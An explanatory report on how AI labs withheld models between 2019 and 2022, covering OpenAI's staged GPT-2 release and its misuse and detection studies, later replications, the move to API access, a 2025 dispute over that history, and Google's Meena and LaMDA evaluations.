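# Frontier AI labs withholding models while ahead, from GPT-2 to the ChatGPT launch

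## What withholding a model means, and what was normal in 2018

Between February 2019 and November 2022, three AI developers each withheld, for a time, a model they judged to be ahead of what the public could use. OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, held back the text generator GPT-2 in 2019. Google announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in 2021 and Imagen, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in 2022, but at first did not let outsiders use either. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had a working version of its assistant Claude in 2022 but did not launch it. The period ended on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public.

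Withholding a model means not giving outsiders the trained model, whether or not the developer publishes the method or discloses that the model exists. People have since cited the episodes in this report to argue that the labs were ahead and acted for safety, that withholding slowed AI development, and that labs would give up a lead if safety required it. These claims need different evidence, and they are easy to confuse if "release" is treated as a single act.

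### What training produces

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. Given "She poured the tea into the", a good model puts most of the probability on "cup" and a little on "pot" or "sink". To write, the program picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and runs again. A model trained on text from the web can translate, summarize and answer questions this way, because that text contains many examples of people doing those things.

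The developer starts with a very large set of random numbers and runs real text through the program. Wherever the model gave a low probability to the word that came next, the training software adjusts the numbers slightly to raise that probability. After many adjustments, the developer saves the numbers, which are called the model weights. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model without the developer's help. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, the largest version had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Those weights take up a few gigabytes, so they fit on a memory stick. Image models like Imagen are also saved as a file of weights, though they learn from pictures with captions.

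A model's weights are expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy, so anyone who downloads them gets the benefit of the training without paying for it. When OpenAI described the first GPT model in 2018, it reported that training had taken a month on eight graphics processors, and said it was releasing the model so that nobody else would have to repeat the work. Adapting a finished model to a particular job, called fine-tuning, is far cheaper. In November of that year Google released a language model named BERT, and Devlin and Chang (2018) wrote in *Open Sourcing BERT* that readers could turn it into a leading question-answering system in about 30 minutes on one of Google's cloud chips.

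### Papers, weights, APIs and products

A developer with a finished model can do four separate things with it, in any combination.

A lab can publish a paper, which teaches readers the method but leaves them to train a model themselves. This is called replication, and its difficulty varies enormously. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) cites an attempt to reproduce the results of 255 papers, which succeeded for 63.5% of them. The success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Some of that gap may be due to selection, since authors who trusted their results had more reason to help. Famous systems fare better. The same report notes that other teams had reproduced both BERT and AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, within months of release, if not weeks. A detailed paper shortens a lab's lead,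 which is the time a rival would need to match its best model.

Publishing the weights is more drastic, because nobody can take them back. People who download a model can fine-tune it for purposes its developer dislikes or remove its content filters, and the developer can't monitor this. Open weights are still not fully open source, a term that *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reserves for releases that also include the source code, the training data and the rest of the production workflow.

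An application programming interface, or API, lets a customer's software send text to the developer's servers and get the model's output back, while the weights stay private. The developer can log what people ask, limit how much they ask and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. It can also admit only approved users, which is known as gated access. OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, this way from June 2020. Outsiders can still learn a little about a model through an API. Researchers used testing software from EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models that OpenAI was serving.

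Launching a product means building the model into something people can use without programming skills. This is the step that changes ordinary people's lives, and *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) argues that it calls for much more rigorous testing and auditing than a research model gets. It is also the step that most endangers an established company's reputation, because the public sees the model's mistakes.

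### From fully closed to fully open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) groups release options into six levels, with examples from systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022. The examples show only how each developer first released its system.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement, a paper or hand-picked samples | Google's Imagen |
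| Gradual or staged | Fuller access step by step, with time for study in between | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A web page or chat window for sending inputs | OpenAI's ChatGPT |
| Cloud-based or API | Access for their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community |

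Outside researchers can examine systems lower in the table more thoroughly, and developers have less control over their misuse. Most of the cases from 2019 to 2022 are near the top. GPT-2 was a staged release, in four sizes over nine months. Imagen was fully closed, although Google described it publicly. LaMDA was also fully closed when Google announced it, as was Claude during the months of 2022 before Anthropic offered it to outside users. ChatGPT was hosted and open to the public from its first day, with its weights private.

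A single scale from closed to open combines several separate choices. "Staged" describes timing, while "hosted" and "downloadable" describe what people receive. Gating determines who receives it, and Solaiman treats it as a choice that a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) had already drawn a cleaner distinction between a release's content, timing and distribution. That distinction suits GPT-2 better because OpenAI varied all three. It published a small version first and larger ones later, and in the meantime shared the largest with selected partners.

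Solaiman found that limited and closed releases of language models became more common after GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters (weights) tended to be more open, and larger ones, especially from big companies, tended to be more closed. Google and its sister company DeepMind accounted for most of the fully closed systems. OpenAI was the company that most often restricted access without closing it off. Solaiman does not claim that the survey is exhaustive, and it records what developers did but doesn't show why they did it.

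### Restraint in release and restraint in development

All six levels concern what outsiders get. None of them measures what the lab trains next, and the two can come apart completely.

Suppose a lab finishes a model in January and shows it to nobody until the following January, but finishes a bigger model in June and a still bigger one in December. The lab has shown release restraint, which means delaying or limiting access to a model while continuing to build better ones. It has not shown development restraint, which means delaying or limiting the training of more capable models. When the first model comes out, the public assumes it is the lab's best, but the lab already has two better ones. This gap between what privately held models can do and what the public has seen or used is an overhang, and here the lab's caution about release created it. A lab could also do the reverse by publishing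 the weights of all its models and then declining to train anything larger.

Bommasani and colleagues describe deploying a model as a separate decision from building it. Withholding a particular model is a sensible response to the worry that strangers will misuse it, since spammers, for example, can't use a model they can't access. It does much less to address worries about where the technology is heading, because the lab itself keeps developing it. Withholding the model might still slow other developers if they would have learned something from it, but that claim needs evidence about those developers.

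Withholding a model is also much easier for outsiders to observe than deciding not to train a bigger one. Anyone can check whether a model is available to download, but a lab without a bigger model might just as well have been short of chips or had a training run fail.

### Publishing before 2019

In 2018, machine-learning groups published almost everything about the best-known language models. OpenAI released the first GPT model, and Google released BERT with a paper, source code, several trained versions and the code to repeat the training. Bommasani and colleagues write that releasing code and datasets had increasingly become the norm, helped by free software that made it easy to build on other people's work. They name GPT-2 and GPT-3 among the models that began to reverse the trend. When the publisher of *Nature* planned a machine-learning journal behind a paywall, researchers objected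 publicly, and Whittlestone and Ovadya cite the backlash as a sign of how strongly the field valued openness.

Fewer than half of the papers accepted in 2018 at NeurIPS, the field's premier conference, came with code by the time of the final version, according to Pineau and colleagues. The share reached 74.4% in 2019, after the organisers began to ask for code without requiring it. These figures do not show how many papers came with model weights. In *State of the Art*, Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018) checked 400 papers from two other leading AI conferences against a list of details that another team would need to reproduce the results. No paper supplied all of them, and on average the papers documented between 20% and 30% of the details in each category. They add that publishers did not require authors to share data or code.

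Authors in industry had their own reasons for withholding material. When the NeurIPS organisers proposed their code policy, the objections they heard most often included confidential data, proprietary software and the amount of computing needed to repeat the work. Respondents to a survey of machine-learning researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), thought the field should encourage people to share code, training data and trained models, but not require it.

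In 2018 most of the field endorsed openness, but many papers fell short of it. The landmark language models were among the better examples. Withholding something was ordinary. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that few researchers or labs always published systems that others could run, and that their reasons were often practical and commercial. OpenAI stood out in February 2019 because it had released its previous model in full and now gave the danger of misuse as its reason for not doing so again.

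In 2018, OpenAI adopted a Charter, a short statement of principles for its work towards artificial general intelligence, which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said it published most of its research at the time, but added, "we expect that safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

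The Charter line is about release. But on development, the Charter commits OpenAI to being at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because OpenAI believed advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI also promised to stop competing and start helping if another project that shared its values and concern for safety came close to building general intelligence first. It suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Otherwise, a reader of the Charter in 2018 should have expected OpenAI to keep building more powerful models and publish less about them.

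### Timeline, February 2019 to March 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and publishes only the smallest version |
| May 2019 | OpenAI publishes the second-smallest version and shares the two larger ones with partners |
| August 2019 | OpenAI publishes the third of the four versions |
| November 2019 | OpenAI publishes the full GPT-2 model |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes a paper on GPT-3 without the weights |
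| June 2020 | OpenAI opens an API to approved users |
| May 2021 | Google announces LaMDA |
| January 2022 | Google publishes a paper on LaMDA |
| April 2022 | OpenAI announces the image model DALL·E 2 |
| May 2022 | Google publishes a paper on Imagen without the model |
| Summer 2022 | Anthropic finishes training the first version of Claude |
| August 2022 | Stability AI publishes the weights of the image model Stable Diffusion |
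| August 2022 | Google starts letting small groups of users try LaMDA in a test app |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| February 2023 | Google announces Bard, a chatbot that runs on LaMDA |
| 14 March 2023 | Anthropic launches Claude |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI launches GPT-4 |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard to users in the United States and Britain |

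## Release in stages: OpenAI's GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a technical paper on GPT-2, along with the smallest of the model's four versions and the code needed to generate text with it. OpenAI withheld the largest version, the training code and the dataset.

The largest version could continue a prompt for a page or more and stay coherent. OpenAI reported that it usually took a few tries to get a good sample. About half the attempts were reasonable on subjects that came up often in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. The model could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Its most striking gain was on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from the long passage before it. The score, perplexity, is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. People score about 1 to 2.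 GPT-2 scored 8.6, and the previous record for a program was 99.

OpenAI said it was worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. It called its decision to withhold the model an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months. It knew that some other researchers could copy the model, but thought that withholding it would limit how many organisations did so at first and give everyone else more time to discuss the consequences.

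OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 cited "concerns about malicious applications". It did not call the model "too dangerous to release", although people often remember it that way. The stronger wording spread early, and it is unclear who used it first. By 19 March, *Why is there outrage about the OpenAI massive language model?* (Hudek, 2019) already said that OpenAI had decided the model was "too dangerous". OpenAI had announced a precaution that it thought might be mistaken, not a verdict on GPT-2.

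OpenAI did not say at first that it would release GPT-2 in stages, and it may not have planned to. Its February post did not promise any larger versions. OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second-smallest model. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described this as a revision of OpenAI's stance. By November, OpenAI was referring to its "original staged release plan".

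OpenAI's early posts listed two of the models at 117 million and 345 million parameters, but it later listed the same models at 124 million and 355 million.

| Published | Size as first stated | Size as later stated | Cornell credibility score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 117 million | 124 million | no score reported |
| May 2019 | 345 million | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 762 million | 774 million | 6.72 |
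| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 1.558 billion | 6.91 |

When deciding on the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how much demand there was for beneficial uses, and how soon others were likely to publish something similar. It judged that many groups could already train a model as good as the one it was about to release. So rivals' ability to build similar models influenced the schedule from early on, along with OpenAI's own findings about harm.

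### What OpenAI and its partners found

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is the fullest account of the nine months. Most of its authors worked at OpenAI, and several others came from the partner institutions whose results it reports. It is therefore not an independent review, but it is frank about what its authors could not find out.

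OpenAI gave four institutions access to the unreleased models, either under a non-commercial legal agreement or through a secure interface for generating text. Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's output. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at what extremists could do with it. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting the output of fine-tuned models. Each agreement took extensive negotiation, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that there was no standard way to share a model.

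Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain ran the Cornell studies. In the first, they gave GPT-2 the opening of a real *New York Times* article and had it write the rest, and a person picked out the most readable results. OpenAI reported in August that in one group of readers, 72% found the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for the real ones. Hand-picking makes the model look better than it is, but a propagandist with enough time would also do it. The second study replaced the human editor with a script that screened out obvious faults such as stray advertisements. Kreps and McCain combined readers' ratings of the text's clarity, accuracy and believability into the scores in the table. Many readers noticed factual errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

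OpenAI said the small gap between the two largest models, 6.72 against 6.91, made it more inclined to publish the largest. This argument is about the extra harm from one more release, given that the 774-million model was already out, and does not show that either model was safe. The larger increase, from 6.07 to 6.72, came with the 774-million model, which OpenAI released in August even though it wrote at the time that results like Cornell's made it more cautious about releasing language models.

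Detection improved over the nine months but stayed well short of what OpenAI thought platforms would need. In May it published a simple detector that could tell the smallest model's text from human writing 88% of the time and the largest model's 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By November a better detector was right about 95% of the time on the largest model. OpenAI had estimated that a system in real use would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

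The difference between 95% and 99.9% accuracy matters more than it seems to, because people write most of the text online. Suppose a website checks a million posts, of which a machine wrote 10,000, with a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds. The detector catches 9,500 of the machine's posts but also flags 49,500 by people, so more than four in five of the posts it flags are human. At 99.9%, it catches 9,990 and wrongly flags 990. Fine-tuning also made detection harder. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its simpler detectors fell to 76%. OpenAI concluded that platforms would also have to look at metadata, such as how fast an account posts and how many accounts share an internet address, as they already did against human spammers.

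The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. The models wrote consistent propaganda for each position. An existing detector missed most of this text, but it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so even if it flagged only one or two in a hundred posts from a single source, an analyst would have good reason to suspect that source of using a language model. The experiment showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 if they had the weights, but the researchers did not test whether extremists wanted to, or whether machine-written propaganda would persuade anyone whom human-written propaganda did not.

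To find out whether anyone was misusing GPT-2, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising harassment. It found people discussing misuse, but no malicious code and no large-scale abuse. Most of these people didn't understand the technology well enough to do much with it. Solaiman and colleagues believed that media attention after the February announcement had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. If so, OpenAI drew the interest of some of the people it was worried about by announcing that the model might be dangerous.

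Forums only reveal people who discuss their plans in public. Solaiman and colleagues divided possible attackers into amateurs, moderately skilled programmers who might build a spam tool, and well-funded professional groups, such as those working for states. They wrote that the professional groups had the most resources and motivation to misuse GPT-2 and were the hardest to observe. They added that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting these groups. They also mentioned, without details, that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

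The finding of "no strong evidence of misuse" is also hard to interpret. For most of the nine months the public had only the smaller models, so we would expect little misuse whether GPT-2 was harmless or withholding the larger versions had worked. OpenAI could only find out which was true by watching what happened after November, when it could no longer take the model back.

OpenAI published the full model, including its weights, in November 2019. Other groups had released larger language models since August, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release. By the end, OpenAI was holding the model back to demonstrate a procedure, since the delay could hardly still have been keeping the capability out of circulation.

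### The copies

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size version. It said these conversations were difficult because they involved secret work and it was often unclear whom to ask. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that they had largely failed to learn how far along the replication efforts were. Before the February announcement, OpenAI hadn't known whether any other lab was about to publish a similar model.

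Connor Leahy, then a student at the Technical University of Munich, nearly published a replica of GPT-2. He had trained a model with 1.5 billion weights in about a week, on hardware he described in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* as more powerful than OpenAI's, and in June 2019 he announced that he would release it. He changed his mind after conversations with OpenAI staff and other researchers, and said so publicly on 13 June. He still thought most of his original arguments were right, but he had come to believe that the field needed a habit of respecting safety concerns, even ones that turned out to be wrong, before somebody built something truly dangerous.

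His model also did not work very well. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) reports a perplexity of 109 on LAMBADA, where OpenAI's model scored 8.6 and the record before GPT-2 was 99. He doubted that his version was even as dangerous as OpenAI's smallest one, and blamed differences in his training setup and beginner's mistakes in his early tests. He therefore gave up less than it seemed by not publishing, though he thought someone might have used the model as a shortcut to a better one. His experience also shows that having the paper and enough hardware did not guarantee a good copy.

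In August 2019, after OpenAI had released the 774-million-parameter model, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published a 1.5-billion-parameter version, with its weights, in *OpenGPT-2*. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no earlier experience with language models. They rebuilt the dataset as OpenAI had, by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, and adapted training code from another research group. Google provided the computing time, which they valued at about $50,000, through a programme for researchers. They reported scores similar to OpenAI's on most of the standard tests.

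OpenAI therefore kept a full-size GPT-2 from the public for about six months. For the next two to three months, it withheld only its own copy.

The students got their code from GROVER, a model built to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had described it in May. They released it much as OpenAI released GPT-2: they first worked out who might misuse the model and how, gave other researchers early access, and released the smaller versions before the large ones. The Brown project shows how a staged release can still help others build a model that is being withheld. Publishing GROVER's code did not give anyone a finished model, but it saved the students much of the work of making one.

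Others also followed OpenAI's example, at least for a while. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language models, decided not to release some of its own. AI21 Labs, a start-up, released only a version of its text generator that it described as equivalent in size to the public versions of GPT-2 and GROVER. This suggests that each OpenAI release also raised the limit that more cautious groups set on their own releases.

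### Whether it was worth doing

Critics disputed that the model was much of a threat. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, published by the teaching group fast.ai the day after the announcement, said that the discussion needed to be about scale. It said GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters as the previous GPT, and noted that even OpenAI did not claim to be confident that a larger model would do serious harm. *Dear OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), an open letter in the online AI magazine The Gradient, asked OpenAI to publish the model in full. It compared generated text with Photoshop. A doctored photograph would have fooled almost anyone a century ago, but people have since learned not to trust photographs, and the letter predicted that the same would happen with text.

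Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in the same magazine with *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He argued that the Photoshop comparison fails because people mostly use pictures to back up what they have already put into words. If they stop trusting words, they have nothing more basic to fall back on. His main worry was astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. He wrote that when a US regulator asked for comments on its internet rules, someone flooded it with fake ones, and the fraud was obvious because they were almost identical. A language model could write each one differently. The text would not need to be long or especially coherent for this, so GPT-2's errors, such as describing fires under water, were not much reassurance.

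Zelikman conceded that much of the improvement came from more data and computing power, but he thought that made the result more important, since it suggested that further scaling would keep working.

Some researchers suspected that withholding GPT-2 was a publicity stunt. OpenAI had let selected news outlets try a demo, as Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, and a model its makers would not release was bound to make headlines. The attention was certainly useful to OpenAI, which ended its February announcement by inviting readers to apply for jobs, but that doesn't show that attention was the motive. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute and whose staff had released GROVER in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". This seems about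 right, since OpenAI could have withheld the model with less publicity. But it had said it wanted the field to discuss publication norms, and a quiet decision would not have started that discussion.

Events best supported the objection that GPT-2 was easy to copy. Even Zelikman expected a copy online within months, whatever OpenAI did, and the Brown students proved him right. He also admitted that the governments and companies with the most to gain from such a model were the most able to train their own. EleutherAI, which Leahy later co-founded, based its case for publishing large models mainly on this point. It supposed that the most dangerous 1% of bad actors do more than 99% of the damage, and argued that they are well funded and can get the technology anyway, so withholding it mainly deprives the people who would study it or defend against it.

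Solaiman and colleagues accepted part of this, since they expected staged release to affect mainly low- and mid-level attackers. The two sides still disagree about how much harm those attackers can do. Publishing GPT-2 nine months late would have done almost nothing to stop a state propaganda agency, but it could have helped against thousands of petty spammers, most of whom would never train a model but might download one. EleutherAI's 99% figure is an assumption about how much harm such attackers can do, and OpenAI's forum monitoring didn't measure that harm.

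Critics also argued that secrecy hindered defences against misuse. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for spotting their own output. Zellers and colleagues had found this with GROVER, whose largest version detected text from GROVER models 92% of the time, and argued for releasing such models on that basis. OpenAI replied that publishing a model also enables misuse, and that no detector is foolproof. It then found that a detector built on RoBERTa, a language model that does not generate text, beat one of equivalent size built on GPT-2.

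That result weakens Cohen's argument but doesn't refute it. Outsiders could train detectors for the unreleased versions without having the weights, because in May OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples from each of the four models. But only the partners could fine-tune the largest model as an attacker might and practise detecting the output.

It is harder to measure how much the staged release held back other research. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at OpenAI, said it made him sad to think of the tinkerers who might have built something with the full model, though he thought OpenAI had acted responsibly. By August, people had used the smaller versions to complete computer code, correct grammar and write poetry.

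Many of the defenders thought the precedent mattered more than the model. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chip company Nvidia, said the staged release had not been particularly useful for GPT-2 because the work was easy to replicate, but that later projects might now see staging as an option. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said that a field trying to build artificial general intelligence would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether GPT-2 was dangerous. It is safer to try out a release procedure on a model that would do little harm if the procedure failed, but doing so tells us less about how a lab would handle a model that was dangerous or making it money.

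### From stages to an API

OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, instead of releasing them in stages, and from June 2020 it gave developers and researchers access through its API. It also gated access to DALL·E 2, the image model it announced in April 2022. Under this approach, OpenAI could revoke a user's access later, which it could not do with weights it had already released.

Solaiman and colleagues warned of one danger of this arrangement in November 2019. They wrote that GPT-2 was still awkward to use for mass deception, which created an incentive to build a public service for producing text at scale. They called this a substantial threat because an easy interface lets unskilled people do what previously took skill. Seven months later, OpenAI opened such a service, with controls on who could use it and how.

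The API also gave OpenAI much better information about how people used its models. In 2019 it had been reading forums for hints of what people were doing with the model files on their own computers, but with an API it could observe use directly. Looking back after about two years, OpenAI wrote that misuse had often differed from what it had feared most, and that it could not have learned this without deploying the models. This casts some doubt on the 2019 predictions, which focused on disinformation, and on the value of studying a model mainly before release.

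But gated access gives outside researchers less freedom than staged release did. Anyone could eventually download GPT-2, study its internals and publish what they found without asking OpenAI, while researchers who use an API need the company's permission and see only what it chooses to serve. A company can also sell access to an API, so after 2020 the same decision to keep the weights private could serve safety, revenue or both, and an outsider can't tell which from the decision alone.

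### The argument over GPT-2 in 2025

In the first week of March 2025, OpenAI gave a new explanation for how it had released GPT-2 six years earlier. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single jump, when systems that solved toy problems would turn into systems that could change the world. On that view, the only way to prepare was to rehearse by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now expected progress to be continuous, and so believed that the way to make the next system safe was to release the current one and learn from how people use it. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment.

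Miles Brundage, the second author of the 2019 report, had since left OpenAI and objected within days. TechCrunch quoted his posts in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead criticizes the company for 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (2025). He wrote that GPT-2's release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it, since OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared what it learned at each step. He said none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden jump, and asked what evidence there was that it had been "disproportionate" given what people knew at the time. He granted that, in hindsight, an immediate release would probably have been fine, but said that did not make it responsible beforehand.

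In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, quoted OpenAI's statement as saying that the old view led to "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power". The word "disproportionate" is no longer in the statement. OpenAI seems to have replaced it soon after publication with "outsized", a slightly milder criticism of the people who made the decision.

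The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. The dangers OpenAI listed that February were fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing. These are ordinary crimes and nuisances that a slightly better text generator might make slightly worse, and worrying about them doesn't require a theory about general intelligence. OpenAI also watched how people used the smaller models before it released the larger ones, which was iterative deployment, though not under that name.

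OpenAI's later account does have some basis, because rehearsal was part of the purpose. In its February post, OpenAI presented the decision as an experiment for a field that would eventually need rules about publication, and Clark explicitly called it a source of examples for the time when someone builds general intelligence. But a person can want practice for more powerful systems while expecting them to arrive gradually, and nothing in Clark's remarks or the post depended on a sudden jump.

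Brundage's account also makes the release sound more orderly than it was, because OpenAI had not announced any stages when it first withheld the model. Mowshowitz defended the caution, arguing that iterative deployment lets developers test a model while they can still turn it off. That argument fits GPT-3 better than GPT-2, because in 2019 OpenAI could stop the release at any step but could not recall the weights it had already published.

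Brundage was more concerned about future models than about the history. He thought the passage set up a burden of proof under which people who raise concerns are treated as alarmists and a lab keeps releasing models unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. If GPT-2 becomes the standard example of needless worry, later warnings will be easier to dismiss. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that learning from deployment works best when each release differs only a little from the last, and that OpenAI's future systems might differ a great deal. GPT-2 nearly met that condition, since its four versions were the same design at different sizes.

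In its statement, OpenAI does allow for withholding a future model. If the model's risks outweighed its benefits, OpenAI says it might test the model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release only the tools that the model had helped to make.

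## Publishing the research but not the model: Google's LaMDA and Imagen

On 28 January 2020, less than three months after OpenAI published the last version of GPT-2, Google announced Meena, a chatbot that nobody outside the company could try. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong et al., 2020) explained how Google had built and tested it. Google put transcripts of Meena's conversations online but did not publish the model. It did much the same with Meena's successor, LaMDA, and with the image model Imagen, publishing how each one worked but keeping the weights.

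Meena had 2.6 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for the largest GPT-2. Google trained it for 30 days on 40 billion words from public social media conversations, more than eight times as much text as OpenAI had used for GPT-2.

The researchers had crowd workers chat with Meena about anything they liked. Workers judged whether each reply made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to what the person had just written. Specificity matters because a program can make sense by being dull. The researchers wrote one that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok", and judges found 70% of its replies sensible and none specific. Averaging the two percentages gave Meena an overall score of 79%, compared with 86% for people. Mitsuku, which had won a yearly contest for human-like chatbots five times, scored 56%, though the researchers tested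 its free web version and not the one that competed.

Adiwardana and colleagues also trained many versions of Meena and found that the score rose almost in step with how well a version predicted text. Anyone who read the paper could see that the next step was to train a model that predicted conversation better, and probably a bigger one.

In one of the published conversations, a user said that cows are smart. Meena replied that it had heard of a cow that went to Harvard to study "bovine sciences", and when the user asked about horses, it answered that they go to "Hayvard". The researchers could not find the joke in the training data. But Meena's high score did little to show whether it was safe to use. Judges were supposed to mark factual errors as not making sense, but they could only mark the errors they noticed, and nobody asked them to rate replies for offensiveness or bias.

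Google gave those problems of safety and bias as its reason for withholding Meena. Adiwardana and Luong (2020), in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, suggested uses such as practising a foreign language, but Google said "we are not currently releasing an external research demo". Nichol, whose company makes open-source chatbot software, quoted this line in VentureBeat and predicted that open-source projects would innovate fastest, though he admitted he was biased. The Quint's *Google Has Made a New Chatbot Called Meena* reported that Google also said it might publish the weights "in the coming months to help advance research in this area", but Google never published them.

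### How Google tested LaMDA

Google kept working on the chatbot and renamed it LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, introduced it at the company's developer conference in May 2021 by playing two recorded conversations. LaMDA answered questions as if it were Pluto in one and a paper aeroplane in the other.

The technical paper, *LaMDA*, by Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, followed in January 2022. It described models of three sizes, the largest with 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. Training the largest on 1.56 trillion words of conversation and other web text took 57.7 days on 1,024 of Google's chips, and about 13% more computation than OpenAI had used for GPT-3.

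The LaMDA researchers measured quality much as the Meena team had, but also asked whether each reply was interesting. They added two measurements that addressed Google's reasons for withholding Meena.

Google's researchers wrote a list of safety rules for LaMDA's replies, such as not suggesting something harmful or reinforcing an unfair bias. Crowd workers talked to LaMDA, sometimes deliberately trying to make it break these rules, and other workers judged its replies. A reply passed if, for each rule, at least two of three judges found no violation. The researchers used these judgements to train LaMDA to score its own drafts. For each message it receives, LaMDA produces several possible replies, discards those it scores as too unsafe and chooses the best of the rest. Without this extra training, making the model bigger did not make it much safer.

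Groundedness is the percentage of LaMDA's replies supported by a known source, counting only replies that make claims about the outside world. To raise it, the researchers trained LaMDA to look things up before replying. In one example, a researcher asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and LaMDA's first draft claimed that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró, whose active years ended before her first solo exhibitions. LaMDA ran two searches, found no support for the claim and replaced it with a fact about Gascoigne's background in Japanese flower arrangement and a link to the source.

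Even with these searches, LaMDA's groundedness was 73.2%, so more than a quarter of its factual replies were not supported by a source. It gave a link in 65% of the cases that called for one. In a trial where LaMDA played Mount Everest as a teaching aid, about 30% of its replies contained facts that the judges could not trace to a source. Even with a high groundedness score, its replies would not necessarily have been true, because a source can be wrong.

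Thoppilan and colleagues did not announce any decision about who could use LaMDA. They described their work as "just a recipe" that could eventually lead to versions ready for products. They wrote that LaMDA was still far behind crowd workers on safety and groundedness. They also warned that their safety rules assumed an American setting, that 25- to 34-year-olds were overrepresented among these workers, and that most testers found common failures but missed rare ones. They thought people might use such a model to imitate how a particular person talks and damage that person's reputation.

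These results are a good argument against letting LaMDA answer the public's questions as a Google product, but a weaker one against allowing any outside access. OpenAI was already giving approved developers access to GPT-3, which did not look anything up before answering.

### The dispute inside Google

Some of the people who built LaMDA wanted to release it. The most detailed account is Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report from March 2023. It relies heavily on unnamed sources, and the two researchers at its centre declined to be interviewed.

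Daniel De Freitas, a YouTube engineer, started the chatbot Meena as a side project in about 2018. In 2020 the team asked to release it, at least in a limited way, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020, said that Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Pichai had announced those principles in 2018, around the time that employees protested against Google's work on a military drone project.

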